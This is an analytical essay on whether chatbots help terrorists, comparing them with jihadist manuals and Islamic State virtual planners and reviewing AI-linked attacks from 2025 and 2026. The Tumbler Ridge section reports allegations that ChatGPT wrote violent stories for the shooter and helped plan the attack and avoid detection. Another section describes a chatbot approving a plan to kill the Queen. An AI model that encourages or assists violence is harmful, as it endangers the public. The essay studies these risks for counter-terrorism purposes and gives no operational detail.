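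Most of these people could fill the gaps in their planning by themselves. Few sought extra money, presumably because their plans were cheap. They were weakest at execution, especially at staying undetected. Most made little use of the secrecy that acting alone supposedly allows, since 86% told others about their extremist convictions and 26% revealed a specific intention to attack. Police or intelligence agencies suspected 27% of them of involvement in terrorism while they were preparing. Some of the figures are probably too low, because Schuurman and colleagues had no information about firearms training in 29% of cases or about shooting practice in 33%.

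A chatbot could in principle remind someone to be discreet, but many of these people talked because they wanted others to know, and advice doesn't change that. A chatbot might make more difference for the 29% who had help from others in preparing the attack, including with making explosives or other weapons, because it could replace a helper who might go to the police.

In data on 223 terrorists in the United Kingdom, lone actors were 2.64 times as likely as group members to learn online, according to *Terrorism and the internet*. Would-be bomb makers were also more likely to learn online than other attackers. Lone actors and would-be bomb makers are therefore the obvious users of a chatbot, but they could already use a search engine.

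### Deaths per attack

Lone actors kill fewer people per attack in most comparisons. According to War on the Rocks, a national-security website, the terrorism researcher Ramón Spaaij found an average of 0.62 deaths per lone-actor attack, compared with 1.6 for all terrorist attacks in the same countries. Schuurman and colleagues suggest that limited skill with weapons may explain part of the difference.

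One attack can change such an average a lot. Two hundred attacks averaging 0.62 deaths add up to 124 deaths, and adding Breivik's attack, which killed 77 people, would raise the average to 1.0. The averages also mix attackers who want to kill with attackers who want to destroy property, so a group that bombs empty buildings at night will look incompetent by this measure even if it does exactly what it intends.

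*Deadlier in the U.S.?* (Phillips, 2015) compared attacks in fifteen developed countries from 1970 to 2010. Attacks by organizations tended to be far deadlier overall, but in the United States lone actors were generally deadlier. Phillips argues that strong American counterterrorism makes it hard for organizations to mount a serious attack, while someone working alone is harder to catch. Schuurman and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that guns are easier to get in America.

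The two explanations have different consequences for AI. If Phillips is right, American groups struggle mainly to stay undetected, and a chatbot would help them most by replacing a recruit or a conversation that police might discover. If guns are the reason, lone actors in the United States are deadly because they can buy an effective weapon that takes little skill to use, and they hardly need a chatbot. Both explanations are probably partly right.

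Average deaths per attack also don't account for the number of attacks. Groups commit the vast majority of terrorist violence worldwide. But in the West, lone attackers carried out 93% of fatal terrorist attacks over a recent five-year period, according to Granger's *A Literature Review on How the Internet Embodies Leaderless Resistance*. If AI made Western lone actors slightly more capable, it would therefore affect most of the fatal attacks there, even though each one kills fewer people than a successful attack by an organization might.

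### What the choice of method hides

All these figures undercount failure. McCann (2021) wrote in *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry* that scholars had studied CBRN weapons for two decades without examining the cases in which someone stopped the attacker. Castro-Delgado and colleagues report that 78% of chemical attacks succeeded, but their data exclude failed and undetected plots, so the percentage doesn't measure an attacker's chance of success. Studies also define lone actors differently. Schuurman and colleagues exclude pairs and trios, while another research team, cited in *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*, includes both.

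Better records would fix some of this, but not the bias that arises because attackers choose methods they think they can manage. Someone who considers a bomb, decides it is too difficult and uses a knife instead appears in a database as a knife attacker, with no record that he lacked the skill to build a bomb.

Switches from CBRN to conventional weapons are only occasionally documented. Binder knows of 32 CBRN plots that the attackers themselves abandoned, at least 12 of which led to a conventional plot. In 2016 a couple in Britain planned an attack with ricin and then turned to a homemade bomb. Binder suspects that many people behind successful conventional attacks also looked into CBRN weapons first, though he has no proof.

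An invented example shows how much this can distort the numbers. Suppose 100 people want to set off a bomb. Ninety doubt they can build one and use knives instead. The other ten try, and five succeed. A database would show a 50% success rate for bomb makers, although only 5% of the people who wanted to set off a bomb did so.

AI could change this choice without making anyone more skilled. Schuurman and colleagues argue that people rarely stay motivated to attack unless they believe they can carry it out, and that lone actors may fit their intentions to their perceived abilities. Patient, encouraging explanations from a chatbot could make a difficult project look manageable, whether or not it is.

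Suppose a chatbot persuades 30 of the 90 knife attackers to try a bomb, and that each knife attack would have killed one person while each successful bomb kills ten. If seven of the 30 succeed, 70 people die instead of 30. If the chatbot has given them confidence but little skill and only one succeeds, ten people die, 20 fewer than with knives. That assumes the others give up or get caught, though some would go back to the knife. Still, bomb-making takes longer and gives neighbours and police more to notice.

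The success rate could also fall while the danger rises. In the worse case, 12 of the 40 bomb makers succeed, counting the original ten and the 30 new ones. The number of successful bombings more than doubles, but the success rate drops from 50% to 30%, so an analyst who saw only the rate might conclude that AI was making terrorists less competent.

Organizations also choose attacks they think they can carry out. Ackerman and Jacome describe most terrorists as conservative and imitative, and expect a first successful mass-casualty attack with a CBRN weapon to encourage others by proving that such an attack is possible. A widely reported attack with AI help might have a similar effect on people who have never asked a chatbot about weapons.

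Binder recommends more research into how attackers choose between CBRN and conventional weapons. Research on AI assistance would need evidence of what attackers considered and rejected before attacking. Interviews and seized chat histories are more likely to contain this evidence than a list of attacks.

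## Earlier forms of remote help: online manuals and distant handlers

Lone attackers got remote help long before chatbots existed. Some downloaded manuals written by strangers. From about 2014, others exchanged messages with Islamic State members abroad, who suggested targets and answered questions. A chatbot resembles both sources of help because it was trained on a great deal of written instruction and can answer questions. If remote advice could turn amateurs into capable attackers, it should have done so in some of these earlier cases.

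### What a manual leaves out

In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) argued that terrorists mostly couldn't train themselves online, contrary to the conventional wisdom of the 2000s, because manuals are bad at passing on practical know-how. Kenney called this know-how *mētis*, an ancient Greek term, and included in it both tacit knowledge and familiarity with how a particular city or country works. Manuals are better suited to *techne*, abstract technical knowledge that is the same everywhere and that a writer can break into explicit steps.

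For the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), Kenney spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing militants, police officers and intelligence analysts. One of his examples is a plot from June 2007. In *The new terror*, Malik (2007) wrote that it seemed to bring the car bombs of the Iraqi insurgency to Britain. Two car bombs failed to explode in London. The next day two of the plotters drove a burning car into Glasgow Airport, and the only person who died was one of them. Kenney points out that medical doctors were behind this failed plot, while petty criminals had carried out the London bombings of 2005, which killed 56 people including the bombers.

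The comparison shows that a medical degree doesn't teach anyone to build a bomb. It is weaker evidence about the internet, because two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan, an advantage unrelated to class or education.

Some practical know-how (mētis) is easier to pass on remotely now than it was in 2010. Kenney describes two of the September 11 hijackers, veterans of the fighting in Bosnia, whom al-Qaeda first intended to be pilots. They struggled to learn English and even to rent a flat in California, and they needed help from local residents. A chatbot can translate a lease and explain how renting works, but it can't give anyone manual skill, which takes practice.

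Plotters also face a dilemma about practice, since every rehearsal may attract attention, but people who don't rehearse make mistakes that police can spot. Good advice could ease this dilemma but not remove it. If someone needed four trial runs instead of ten, for example, neighbours would have six fewer chances to notice.

A few people have learned to make bombs from written sources and their own experiments. *'Bomb-Making for Beginners'* (Stenersen, 2013) names Anders Breivik and Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Breivik claimed to have spent 200 hours in two weeks studying explosives online, which is over 14 hours a day and may be a boast. Dhiren Barot, an al-Qaeda member in Britain, researched his plans for months, mainly in ordinary books and articles. Stenersen concludes that someone this dedicated and able doesn't need jihadist manuals. Such people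 wouldn't need a chatbot either, though it would save them time.

### Courses for beginners

Jihadist websites offered far more reading than most beginners could use. By late 2004, one online collection held about 300 Arabic documents, totaling some 10,000 pages. Stenersen (2008) found in *The Internet* that sympathizers produced and distributed much of this material, and that al-Qaeda made little organized effort to train anyone online. She called the internet a "pre-school of jihad" because users treated it as preparation for real training.

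The quality of the material was also a problem. One forum member wrote nearly 800 pages on building a nuclear bomb after studying the subject online for two years. The "experts" who answered questions seemed to have little or no practical experience, and beginners couldn't easily tell good material from bad.

In April 2011 a user of the Shumukh al-Islam forum started an explosives course for beginners, with lessons, homework and an exam. The thread attracted over 19,000 views, but only 58 members posted in it, nine of them regularly, and six took the exam. The main instructor lost his internet access after two weeks. His assistant carried on alone and then disappeared, which ended the course after a month.

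Stenersen thinks the main strength of such courses was the chance to ask questions. They appealed to people who lacked the patience for research and didn't know where to start. A chatbot can show them where to start, and it doesn't disappear partway through the course. But 19,000 views produced only six exam papers, which suggests that most of the audience was only curious and that a better teacher wouldn't have changed that.

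Looking for a teacher could also expose a group to informants. In 2004 and 2005, a three-man cell in Ohio downloaded instruction videos but couldn't judge them or learn from them without help. The men turned for training to a former soldier who was working for the FBI. They might never have approached him if they'd had a chatbot.

In a later paper, *Improved terrorist practical learning potentials from internet-based platforms*, Stenersen argued that better teaching material had made self-study easier, especially for lone actors. She considered interactive training potentially powerful, but thought jihadists had not yet fully exploited it. By then much of this training had probably moved to encrypted apps, where researchers couldn't see it.

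### The virtual planners

In the mid-2010s, military pressure and tighter Turkish border security made it harder for the Islamic State to send trained fighters home to attack the West. According to *"Virtual Planners" in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (2018), its leaders turned to a team of members who found recruits through encrypted apps. HSToday, a homeland-security news site, defines the resulting plots as those in which Islamic State operatives gave sustained guidance online and the plotters had no physical connection to the group, such as earlier training. An organization directed these recruits, so under a strict definition they were not lone actors, but many were physically alone.

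*The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* (Meleagrou-Hitchens and Hughes, 2017) found contact with such handlers in at least eight of 38 Islamic State-inspired plots and attacks in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017, and called the method a game changer. The method was more common in Europe. *Islamic State-Khorasan Province's Virtual Planning* (Dass, 2024) cites a study that found online instruction in at least 16 of 38 plots there.

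Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, analysed 57 virtually directed Islamic State plots from 2014 to 2020 and found that 89% failed, which leaves about six successes. Most of the successful attackers used simple methods, such as knives and vehicles. Dass suggests that plots failed because the authorities could intercept online communications and the people on the ground lacked experience.

That is a much worse record than that of the 55 lone actors whose preparations Schuurman and colleagues studied, about three quarters of whom carried out an attack. But the two samples aren't really comparable, and the 89% is probably too high, because investigators are most likely to find a handler's messages when they arrest a plotter and search his phone. Meleagrou-Hitchens and Hughes mention two plots in France that first looked like the work of unsupervised lone actors but turned out to be linked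 to Rachid Kassim, an Islamic State handler. Other successful attackers may have had handlers whom nobody discovered.

Handlers helped most with planning. Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who had joined the Islamic State in Syria, chose a victim for a young man in Ohio and laid out a plan of attack. Handlers helped less often with technical knowledge, although according to reports in 2021, a man in Iraq had coached a 16-year-old in Germany in making explosives. One handler helped with acquisition by arranging for $700 to reach a recruit in Virginia.

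The most substantial material help went to two brothers in Sydney in 2017. *Operation Silves*, a study of their plot to bomb an airliner, stresses that the Islamic State combined remote guidance with direct logistical support. The group sent them bomb components from Turkey. The brothers reached the airport but gave up, apparently because their luggage was too heavy. They were planning a chemical attack when police arrested them.

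Handlers could do little to help recruits carry out attacks, and some hindered them. The handler who sent the $700 also introduced his recruit to a supposed accomplice who was an FBI informant. Another of his recruits, Emanuel Lutchman, planned an attack in New York State with three accomplices, all working for the FBI.

Much of what handlers provided falls outside the four gaps. They encouraged people, made them feel part of a movement and told them that violence was right. One man contacted Hussain to ask, on a friend's behalf, whether a suicide attack on the police would be religiously permissible.

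### The Cologne ricin plot

In June 2018 German police arrested Sief Allah Hammami, a Tunisian supporter of the Islamic State, in Cologne. He had produced a small amount of ricin. *Emerging Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Threats from Europe's 'Garage Extremists'* (Dass, 2021) reports that German security services thought he had probably followed instructions from the internet. A court later ruled that Hammami and his wife had planned to use the poison in an attack in Germany, according to Police Chief Magazine's *The Rising Threat of Bioterrorism*.

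Hammami had enough technical knowledge to make the toxin, but buying the materials exposed him. The Jamestown Foundation's *Foiled Ricin Plot Raises Specter of 'More Sophisticated' IS-inspired Attacks* reports that an American intelligence service alerted Germany to his online orders. Someone had also reported him to a public anti-terrorism hotline. A chatbot might have reduced the reading he had to do, but he would still have had to order the same materials.

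He was arrested before he could use the ricin, so nobody knows how much harm he could have done. Dass believes that lone actors can carry out small attacks with crude poisons, but that obtaining more dangerous agents and delivering them in lethal amounts remain serious obstacles to killing many people.

He also sees a trend in jihadist CBRN plots. Groups ran the early plots, then virtual planners guided individuals, and more recently isolated sympathizers have encouraged one another. In Norway, a 16-year-old made a poison at home while chatting on Telegram with another Islamic State supporter, apparently for company as well as instructions. Police found that this supporter strongly influenced the boy's decisions.

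### Can a chatbot replace the handler?

In *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), a report by the German broadcaster DW, Dass says that lone actors have to some extent moved from virtual planners to chatbots for support, though he doesn't think AI has replaced human planners. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke (2026) expect chatbots to take over more of the planner's role. Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that plotters in 2025 were already using AI for conversational, personalized guidance.

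The table compares the three kinds of help.

| | Online manual | Distant handler | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | General advice | Targets, timing and whole plans | Plans fitted to the user, unless it refuses |
| Technical knowledge | Instructions of mixed quality | Whatever the handler happens to know | Answers on almost any subject, some of them wrong |
| Acquisition | Little beyond advice | Occasionally money, contacts or parts | Advice, but no money or materials |
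| Execution | No feedback | Encouragement, sometimes accomplices | Troubleshooting, but no practice |
| Risk of exposure | Downloads leave traces | Police can intercept messages or pose as allies | The provider may notice, unless the model runs on the user's own computer |

A chatbot can answer basic questions repeatedly and at any hour. Unlike a human planner, it can't be arrested or killed in an airstrike. That matters because virtually planned plots fell sharply after 2016, and Dass attributes the fall partly to the deaths of important planners. An AI company can close an account, but the user may find another model.

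Adam Hadley, who directs the monitoring organization Tech Against Terrorism, told DW that having a "bomb-making coach" is very different from finding a bomb-making manual. That is fair as far as technical knowledge goes. Chatbots make mistakes that a beginner may not notice, but so did the forum experts, and today's best models contain far more knowledge than most of those experts had.

The comparison with a coach is weaker in other respects. Hussain sought out recruits and wanted them to succeed, whereas a chatbot only responds to people who use it, and AI companies train their models to refuse to help with attacks. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organization that works against online threats, warns in the DW report that AI can validate a user's grievances almost sycophantically. This might replace some of a handler's encouragement, but a chatbot can't speak for the Islamic State or offer anyone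 a place in it.

### What this predicts for lone actors and groups

Dass doubts that AI will make attacks more successful, because success depends on many things besides information. The virtual planners' record supports his view as far as skill is concerned. Their recruits could ask them for advice but still did best with knives and vehicles, which require little of it.

He may be too optimistic about detection. If interception helps explain why 89% of the coached plots failed, someone who asks a chatbot instead of a handler avoids part of that danger. Broekaert and Clarke similarly argue that terrorists need to communicate to plan well, but that communication exposes them, and a chatbot may let them get advice at less risk.

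A small change here could have a large relative effect. About 51 of the 57 plots Dass examined failed. If five of those had escaped detection and succeeded, the number of successes would have risen from six to 11. But if the extra attackers had also used knives, the added harm would have been much smaller than that near-doubling suggests. Many lone actors would also still give themselves away by talking.

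These precedents suggest that AI will help more lone actors get started and some of them avoid informants, but won't make most of them capable of complex attacks. The exceptions would be people like Breivik, who already have patience, money and privacy and mainly lack knowledge.

Groups with their own trainers had less use for remote help. Before 2001, al-Qaeda's bomb-makers taught recruits in person in Afghanistan, and some of those recruits became trainers. Leaders could also correct a bad plan. When José Padilla, an American recruit, proposed building a nuclear bomb from instructions he had found online, his superiors assigned him a conventional attack instead. Online material also lagged behind what fighters knew. Stenersen notes that one weapon from the Iraq war took over five years to appear in an instruction video on a jihadist forum.

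Dass says that online guidance alone often fails to produce a large attack, because a large attack also takes coordination and logistics on the ground. The gunmen who killed more than 130 people at a Moscow concert hall in March 2024 allegedly received guidance over Telegram, but he believes that an existing network in Russia also contributed significantly.

But a group can lose its trainers. Broekaert and Clarke report that the Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. A chatbot could have given their replacements some of the missing technical knowledge, but they would still have needed time to practise.

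## Recent plots in which individuals used chatbots

People have used chatbots in a growing number of attacks and plots since the beginning of 2025. If earlier forms of remote help are a good guide, chatbots should mainly have helped these people get started and avoid informants, and done less to improve their skills. The public record is now large enough to check this roughly, but much too small to measure the effects.

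### Collections of cases

In October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*. The overview counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since January 2025 that involved generative AI, and analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a part. It leaves out people who used AI only to make or spread propaganda. In one recent case, police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, and they allege that the teenager used AI in the planning.

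Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, drew on their own database of that year's plots and attacks in which people used AI for operational planning. They found a notable rise in such cases and three main uses. People learned from chatbots about subjects ranging from staying undetected to making explosives. They visualized their plans, for example by generating images of the attack. They also refined their tactics with step-by-step advice for their own situation, including how to obtain materials. These uses help with part of each of the four gaps, apart from the physical work. An image of an attack may make a vague plan feel more real to the person who asked for it, though it doesn't close any of the gaps.

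Both collections include only plots in which someone discovered the AI use and made it public. They leave out attackers who didn't use chatbots, so they can't show whether attackers who use chatbots succeed more often.

Counts of all attacks help put these plots in proportion. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, lists 74 incidents in the United States, of which 39 were attacks and 35 were plots that the authorities disrupted. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted 45 completed, foiled and failed attacks in the EU in 2025. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that most of the European cases involved lone actors or small cells using simple methods, and that stabbings were the most common.

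Together that makes 119 incidents in a year. ICCT's twelve plots span roughly 22 months, or six to seven a year, which would be about 5% of the total. The real share is probably higher, since police don't always search for chatbot use or announce it when they find it. The two counts also use different definitions. Europol's total includes no attack in Finland, although a widely reported Finnish school stabbing that year involved ChatGPT.

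The table lists seven of the better-known cases. The last two columns are judgements.

| Case | Attackers | Outcome | Reported use of AI | Main gap it touched | Would a search engine have served? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | One soldier | Explosion; only he died | Questions about explosives and ammunition | Technical knowledge | Yes |
| Israel, March 2025 | One teenager | Attempted stabbing | Consulted ChatGPT beforehand | Unclear | Probably |
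| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Two men | Explosion; only the bomber died | Allegedly, research on explosives | Technical knowledge | Mostly |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | One 16-year-old | Three girls wounded | Manifesto and preparation | Planning | For the preparation, mostly |
| New York, June 2025 | One man | Device thrown onto subway tracks; arrest | By his own account, help making the device | Technical knowledge | Probably |
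| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | One 18-year-old | Eight people killed | Allegedly, violent stories and help with planning | Planning | For facts, probably; for the conversation, no |
| Montreal, August 2026 | One teenager | Arrest before any attack | Allegedly, planning | Planning | Unknown |

Six of the seven cases involved a single attacker, and six got as far as an attack or an attempt, compared with only about half the incidents in ISD's American figures. It would be wrong to credit chatbots with the difference, since these seven cases are well known partly because most led to an attack or an attempt. A plot that police stop early attracts less attention, and its details may stay sealed for years.

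At least four of the eight attackers or suspects were teenagers. This fits a wider trend in the EU, where about a third of the people arrested on suspicion of terrorism in 2025 were under 18, according to Cook (2026), in *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*. It also fits young people's heavy use of chatbots, for homework and other purposes.

### Two car bombs

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. The local sheriff called this a game changer. The Counter Extremism Project's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism* describes the case as the first known criminal use of ChatGPT on such a scale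 in the United States.

OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet and had warned him against illegal activity. That seems right, based on the published evidence. His questions had short factual answers, which he could have found through a search engine with a little more effort. He also seemed unlikely to need a chatbot, because he had military training and years of experience.

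A Special Forces soldier who used ChatGPT killed only himself in an explosion, but he may not have been trying to kill anyone else. He left notes calling the explosion a wake-up call and denying that it was terrorism. The crude result therefore isn't good evidence that he lacked skill or that ChatGPT's advice was bad.

The Palm Springs case looks closer to what people worry about. On May 17, 2025, Guy Bartkus, a 25-year-old who objected to people having children, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. My Privacy Blog, a website on digital privacy, lists this attack and the one in Las Vegas as the first documented cases on American soil in which attackers used popular chatbots. In the criminal complaint against Daniel Park, an alleged accomplice, federal investigators stated that Bartkus's records from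 an AI chat application showed he had researched how to make powerful explosions.

Bartkus apparently lacked technical knowledge, so a chatbot may have helped him more than it helped Livelsberger. But in their complaint, prosecutors alleged that he also had a good deal of help from Park, who had shipped him large amounts of material for explosives and spent about two weeks at his house, where the two men ran experiments in the garage. If so, Park provided much of the material Bartkus needed, and the experiments gave both men some hands-on practice, which a chatbot cannot provide. The two men were an autonomous cell rather than a lone actor, even though only one of them drove to the clinic.

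Park died in federal custody in June 2025, before the allegations could be tested at trial. The complaint against him does not establish how much the chatbot contributed. Bartkus already had an interest in explosives and a partner who shared his views, and material on explosives is widely available online. The chatbot could have shown him which of that material to trust, or it could have added little to what he could find himself.

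### Two school attacks

In May 2025 a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) reports that he had used generative AI to draft a manifesto and prepare for the attack. GNET, an academic network on extremism and technology, reports that the purported manifesto described girls as "easier targets". Stabbing classmates takes little technical knowledge, so a chatbot could add little of it. AI did help with writing, which a search engine can't do. A manifesto doesn't make an attack more likely to succeed, but it may matter a great deal to an attacker who wants an audience.

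The deadliest of these cases happened in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, including five students at the local secondary school, before shooting herself. *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents* (Owen, 2026) describes filings from lawsuits against OpenAI that quote her conversations with ChatGPT, including advice it allegedly gave her on the day of the attack.

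The alleged conversations went on for a long time. Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT about violent thoughts in spring 2025, according to the lawsuit covered in Johnson (2026), *'Barbie with a body count'*. The plaintiffs also allege that the chatbot wrote violent stories for her (Global News, *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter*) and helped her plan the attack and avoid detection. The claims come from people suing OpenAI. They rest partly on quoted chat logs, which are stronger evidence than recollection, but lawyers chose the quotations.

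A shooting takes some planning, a gun and the willingness to kill. Search engines could already supply the facts a school shooter might look up, and many earlier school shooters carried out their attacks without AI. But a search engine doesn't write stories about a user's violent fantasies or discuss them with the user for months. If the allegations are accurate, ChatGPT played a role similar to that of Islamic State handlers, whose recruits often needed encouragement more than instruction.

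On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, at Windsor Castle. He had told his AI "girlfriend", a chatbot named Sarai, that he planned to kill the Queen, and it had replied approvingly. This was almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, and Sarai was a much weaker system, but it could make Chail feel that someone was on his side without any knowledge of weapons or the castle.

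In these cases, more technical help has not so far meant more deaths. The two bombings, where technical advice should matter most, killed only the bombers, while the shooting, where it matters least, killed eight people. This pattern was familiar before AI, but the sample is tiny and both bombs could easily have killed bystanders.

### Did any of these attackers need AI?

Writing in September 2025 about the cases in Las Vegas, Pirkkala and New York, Wells found no sign that AI had provided a capability that would have been hard to get another way. He also doubted that at least two of the three should count as terrorism.

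Wells's best argument is a comparison with organized crime. Criminals quickly took up generative AI for fraud with faked voices and faces, false identity documents, and cybercrime that would previously have been beyond their skills. Terrorists have had access to many of the same cheap, easy tools but have achieved far less with them. The usual explanations don't account for this difference very well, since old, hierarchical criminal organizations have adopted AI too. Wells suggests that terrorists may find their existing methods good enough.

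The comparison with fraud counts strongly against the claim that AI has already transformed terrorism, but less strongly against a more modest claim. A fraudster can try a thousand victims in a week and learn from each, whereas most lone attackers try once. Even if AI helped both equally, the effect would appear in fraud statistics years before it appeared in terrorism statistics.

Sceptics argue more broadly that chatbots save attackers time without giving them new abilities. CSIS points out that much of the information useful for planning an attack was already online, and that AI mainly organizes it and tailors it to the user faster. People could study a target from their laptops long before 2022. Terrorists have also tended to adopt new ways to communicate, such as social media and live-streaming, faster than new weapons. Guns, knives and vehicles are cheap and reliable. Chatbots also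 make confident mistakes, which leave attackers who trust them worse off than if they had not asked.

The growing number of cases doesn't refute this. Wells predicted that AI would appear in more investigations simply because more people were using chatbots instead of search engines. If 5 of 100 plotters use a chatbot for some of their research one year, and 40 of 100 do a few years later because 40% of everyone does by then, the number of AI-assisted plots rises eightfold. But there are still 100 plotters, and they may be no more dangerous than before.

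The sceptics have a strong case about the technical side of the 2025 cases. Nobody has published evidence that Livelsberger, Bartkus or the man in New York learned anything from a chatbot that they could not have found elsewhere. Later cases don't change this much. In May 2026, for example, Indian investigators alleged that the main accused in the Red Fort bombing in Delhi had used YouTube as well as ChatGPT to learn about making a rocket.

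But "hard to obtain in another way" is a demanding test. Kaczynski obtained everything he needed without AI, but few people would have persisted as long as he did. Broekaert and Clarke think AI only moderately worsens the more likely kinds of attack, but they add that small gains in efficiency can build up into large effects over time. Kempkey and colleagues judge it likely that AI-assisted planning will raise both the number of attempts and their success rate, though they stress that such judgements are about the direction of the change, not its size.

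The test is also about capability, while the most disturbing allegations from Tumbler Ridge are largely about encouragement. A chatbot that makes someone more willing to attack raises the number of attempts without providing uplift, meaning a better chance of success. Suppose 10,000 people are seriously thinking about violence and 10 of them would act. If long conversations with a chatbot tipped one more person in every 2,000 into acting, there would be 15 attackers, none of them more skilled. The same conversations could also calm some people down, but such cases go unreported. There is no reliable estimate of either effect.

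The chatbots of late 2026 are also much more capable than those of 2024 and early 2025, which people used to plan the attacks Wells assessed. His conclusion about those attacks could be correct and still be a poor forecast of later ones.

### Why court files rarely settle the matter

We can't tell what a chatbot added to a plot without knowing what the attacker would have done without it. Criminal courts seldom need to establish this, because a prosecutor has to prove what the defendant did and intended, not whether he could have found the same answer in a library. Chat logs are useful to prosecutors as evidence of intent.

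No attacker stood trial in the three cases with the most public detail, because Livelsberger, Bartkus and Van Rootselaar all died in their attacks. Park died in jail, so nobody can ask any of the four which chatbot answers they relied on, which they ignored and where else they looked for information.

A chat log alone can make a chatbot's help look greater or smaller than it was, because it shows what someone asked but not which answers he used. A man may ask twenty questions about explosives and then follow a video he watched the year before. Or one of the twenty replies may correct a mistake that had held him back for months, yet look no more important in the log than the others. A suspect who says he "used AI" to make a device, as the man in New York did, could mean either case.

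Civil suits come closer to testing whether a chatbot's help mattered, because the plaintiffs usually have to show that the company's conduct contributed to the harm. That is one reason the Tumbler Ridge litigation has already produced more detail than the other cases. OpenAI tried to keep the shooter's chat logs secret and lost, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. But the families and the province have an incentive to overstate ChatGPT's role, and OpenAI has an incentive to understate it. A settlement could also end the suits before a court decides.

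The most useful evidence would be an attacker's complete search history and chat logs. If someone had searched for weeks, failed at a particular step and then got past it the day a chatbot explained it, that would be a good sign of uplift. Kaczynski's journal made it possible to date his failures in roughly this way. No evidence this clear has come out about any of the recent cases.

### Staying hidden and leaving records

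A lone actor who uses a chatbot avoids some of the conversations with helpers and handlers that exposed earlier plotters. Those people could tell others about the plot or secretly record the plotter for investigators.

Chatbots may also make the earlier stages harder to notice. In July 2026 GNET published an argument that opinions formed in conversation with a chatbot feel like the user's own, because the chatbot reflects the user's language and reasoning. Programmes that try to turn people away from extremism often work by getting them to recognize and reject an outside influence. With a chatbot there may be no recruiter for a parent to worry about or for police to follow. The mechanism is plausible, but it is hard to say how many people it affects.

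Conversations with a commercial chatbot, on the other hand, are stored on the company's servers, where software and staff can review them and a court can order their release. Jihadists are aware of these risks. Broekaert and Clarke report that a media outlet supporting the Islamic State published advice on using ChatGPT safely as early as August 2023, and that the group's Afghan branch discussed the privacy risks of chatbots in its magazine in 2025.

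Some users will keep their questions hidden from AI companies by running a model on their own computer. CSIS counted almost 369,000 text-generating models available for download on one model-sharing site in May 2026, and the independent developers of such models often have little incentive to build in safeguards. Careful users will tend to be the ones who take this step, so company records will expose careless attackers more often than disciplined ones.

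A chat record is also useless as a warning unless someone acts on it. OpenAI flagged Van Rootselaar's conversations and banned her account in June 2025, about eight months before the shooting, but didn't tell the police. Citing the court filings, McQue (2026) reports in *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* that the company stayed silent despite internal warnings. OpenAI said it had seen no credible or imminent plan to hurt anyone, which was its standard for contacting the authorities. After the ban, she still had access through a second account. OpenAI found that account only after the attack, and then contacted the police.

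Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized publicly, and the company promised changes. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 over its failure to warn police. The province also alleges that OpenAI never made the promised changes, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

A report might not have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the household several times over concerns about mental health, and had once taken guns away but later returned them. A warning from OpenAI might have led to another visit with the same result, or it might have made the earlier visits look more serious. OpenAI closed the account but told nobody outside the company, so the police never got to decide whether to act.

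Companies have a reason not to report everything. Many people write about violence because they are novelists, or angry, or frightened by their own thoughts, and CSIS warns that systems for spotting terrorists can cast suspicion on innocent people. Suppose a company flags a million accounts a year for violent content, and 100 of them belong to future attackers. Reporting them all would give the police 10,000 accounts for every attacker. If trained reviewers could cut the million to 1,000 and keep 50 of the attackers, one report in 20 would be right. Police could work with that, but the other 50 attackers would go unreported.

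The Tumbler Ridge case was past the first of these stages, because people at OpenAI had already identified the account and judged it bad enough to ban. Far fewer accounts reach that point, and the case for telling the police about them is stronger.

Information sharing between AI companies is another weakness, since someone banned by one company can move to another. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the US Senate Intelligence Committee, wants to make it easier for AI developers to share information about misuse.

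Chatbot use won't always replace human contact. The boy in Pirkkala used AI and allegedly also shared his manifesto in WhatsApp groups. People who want to be noticed will still tell others, so using a chatbot creates another record of their plans without removing the risk that someone they told will report them. The attackers who benefit are those who would otherwise have told others only because they needed advice.

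Whether chatbots make lone attackers easier or harder to catch depends on how often AI companies report them. In a hypothetical group of 100 lone plotters, 40 are caught because someone they confided in tells the police. With chatbots, some no longer need to confide in anyone, so only 35 are caught this way. For the police to catch 40 again, companies would have to report five of the other 65 in time, or about one in 13. The total would rise to 41 or 42 if companies reported one in ten, but would be only about 36 if they reported one in fifty.

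## How organized groups use AI

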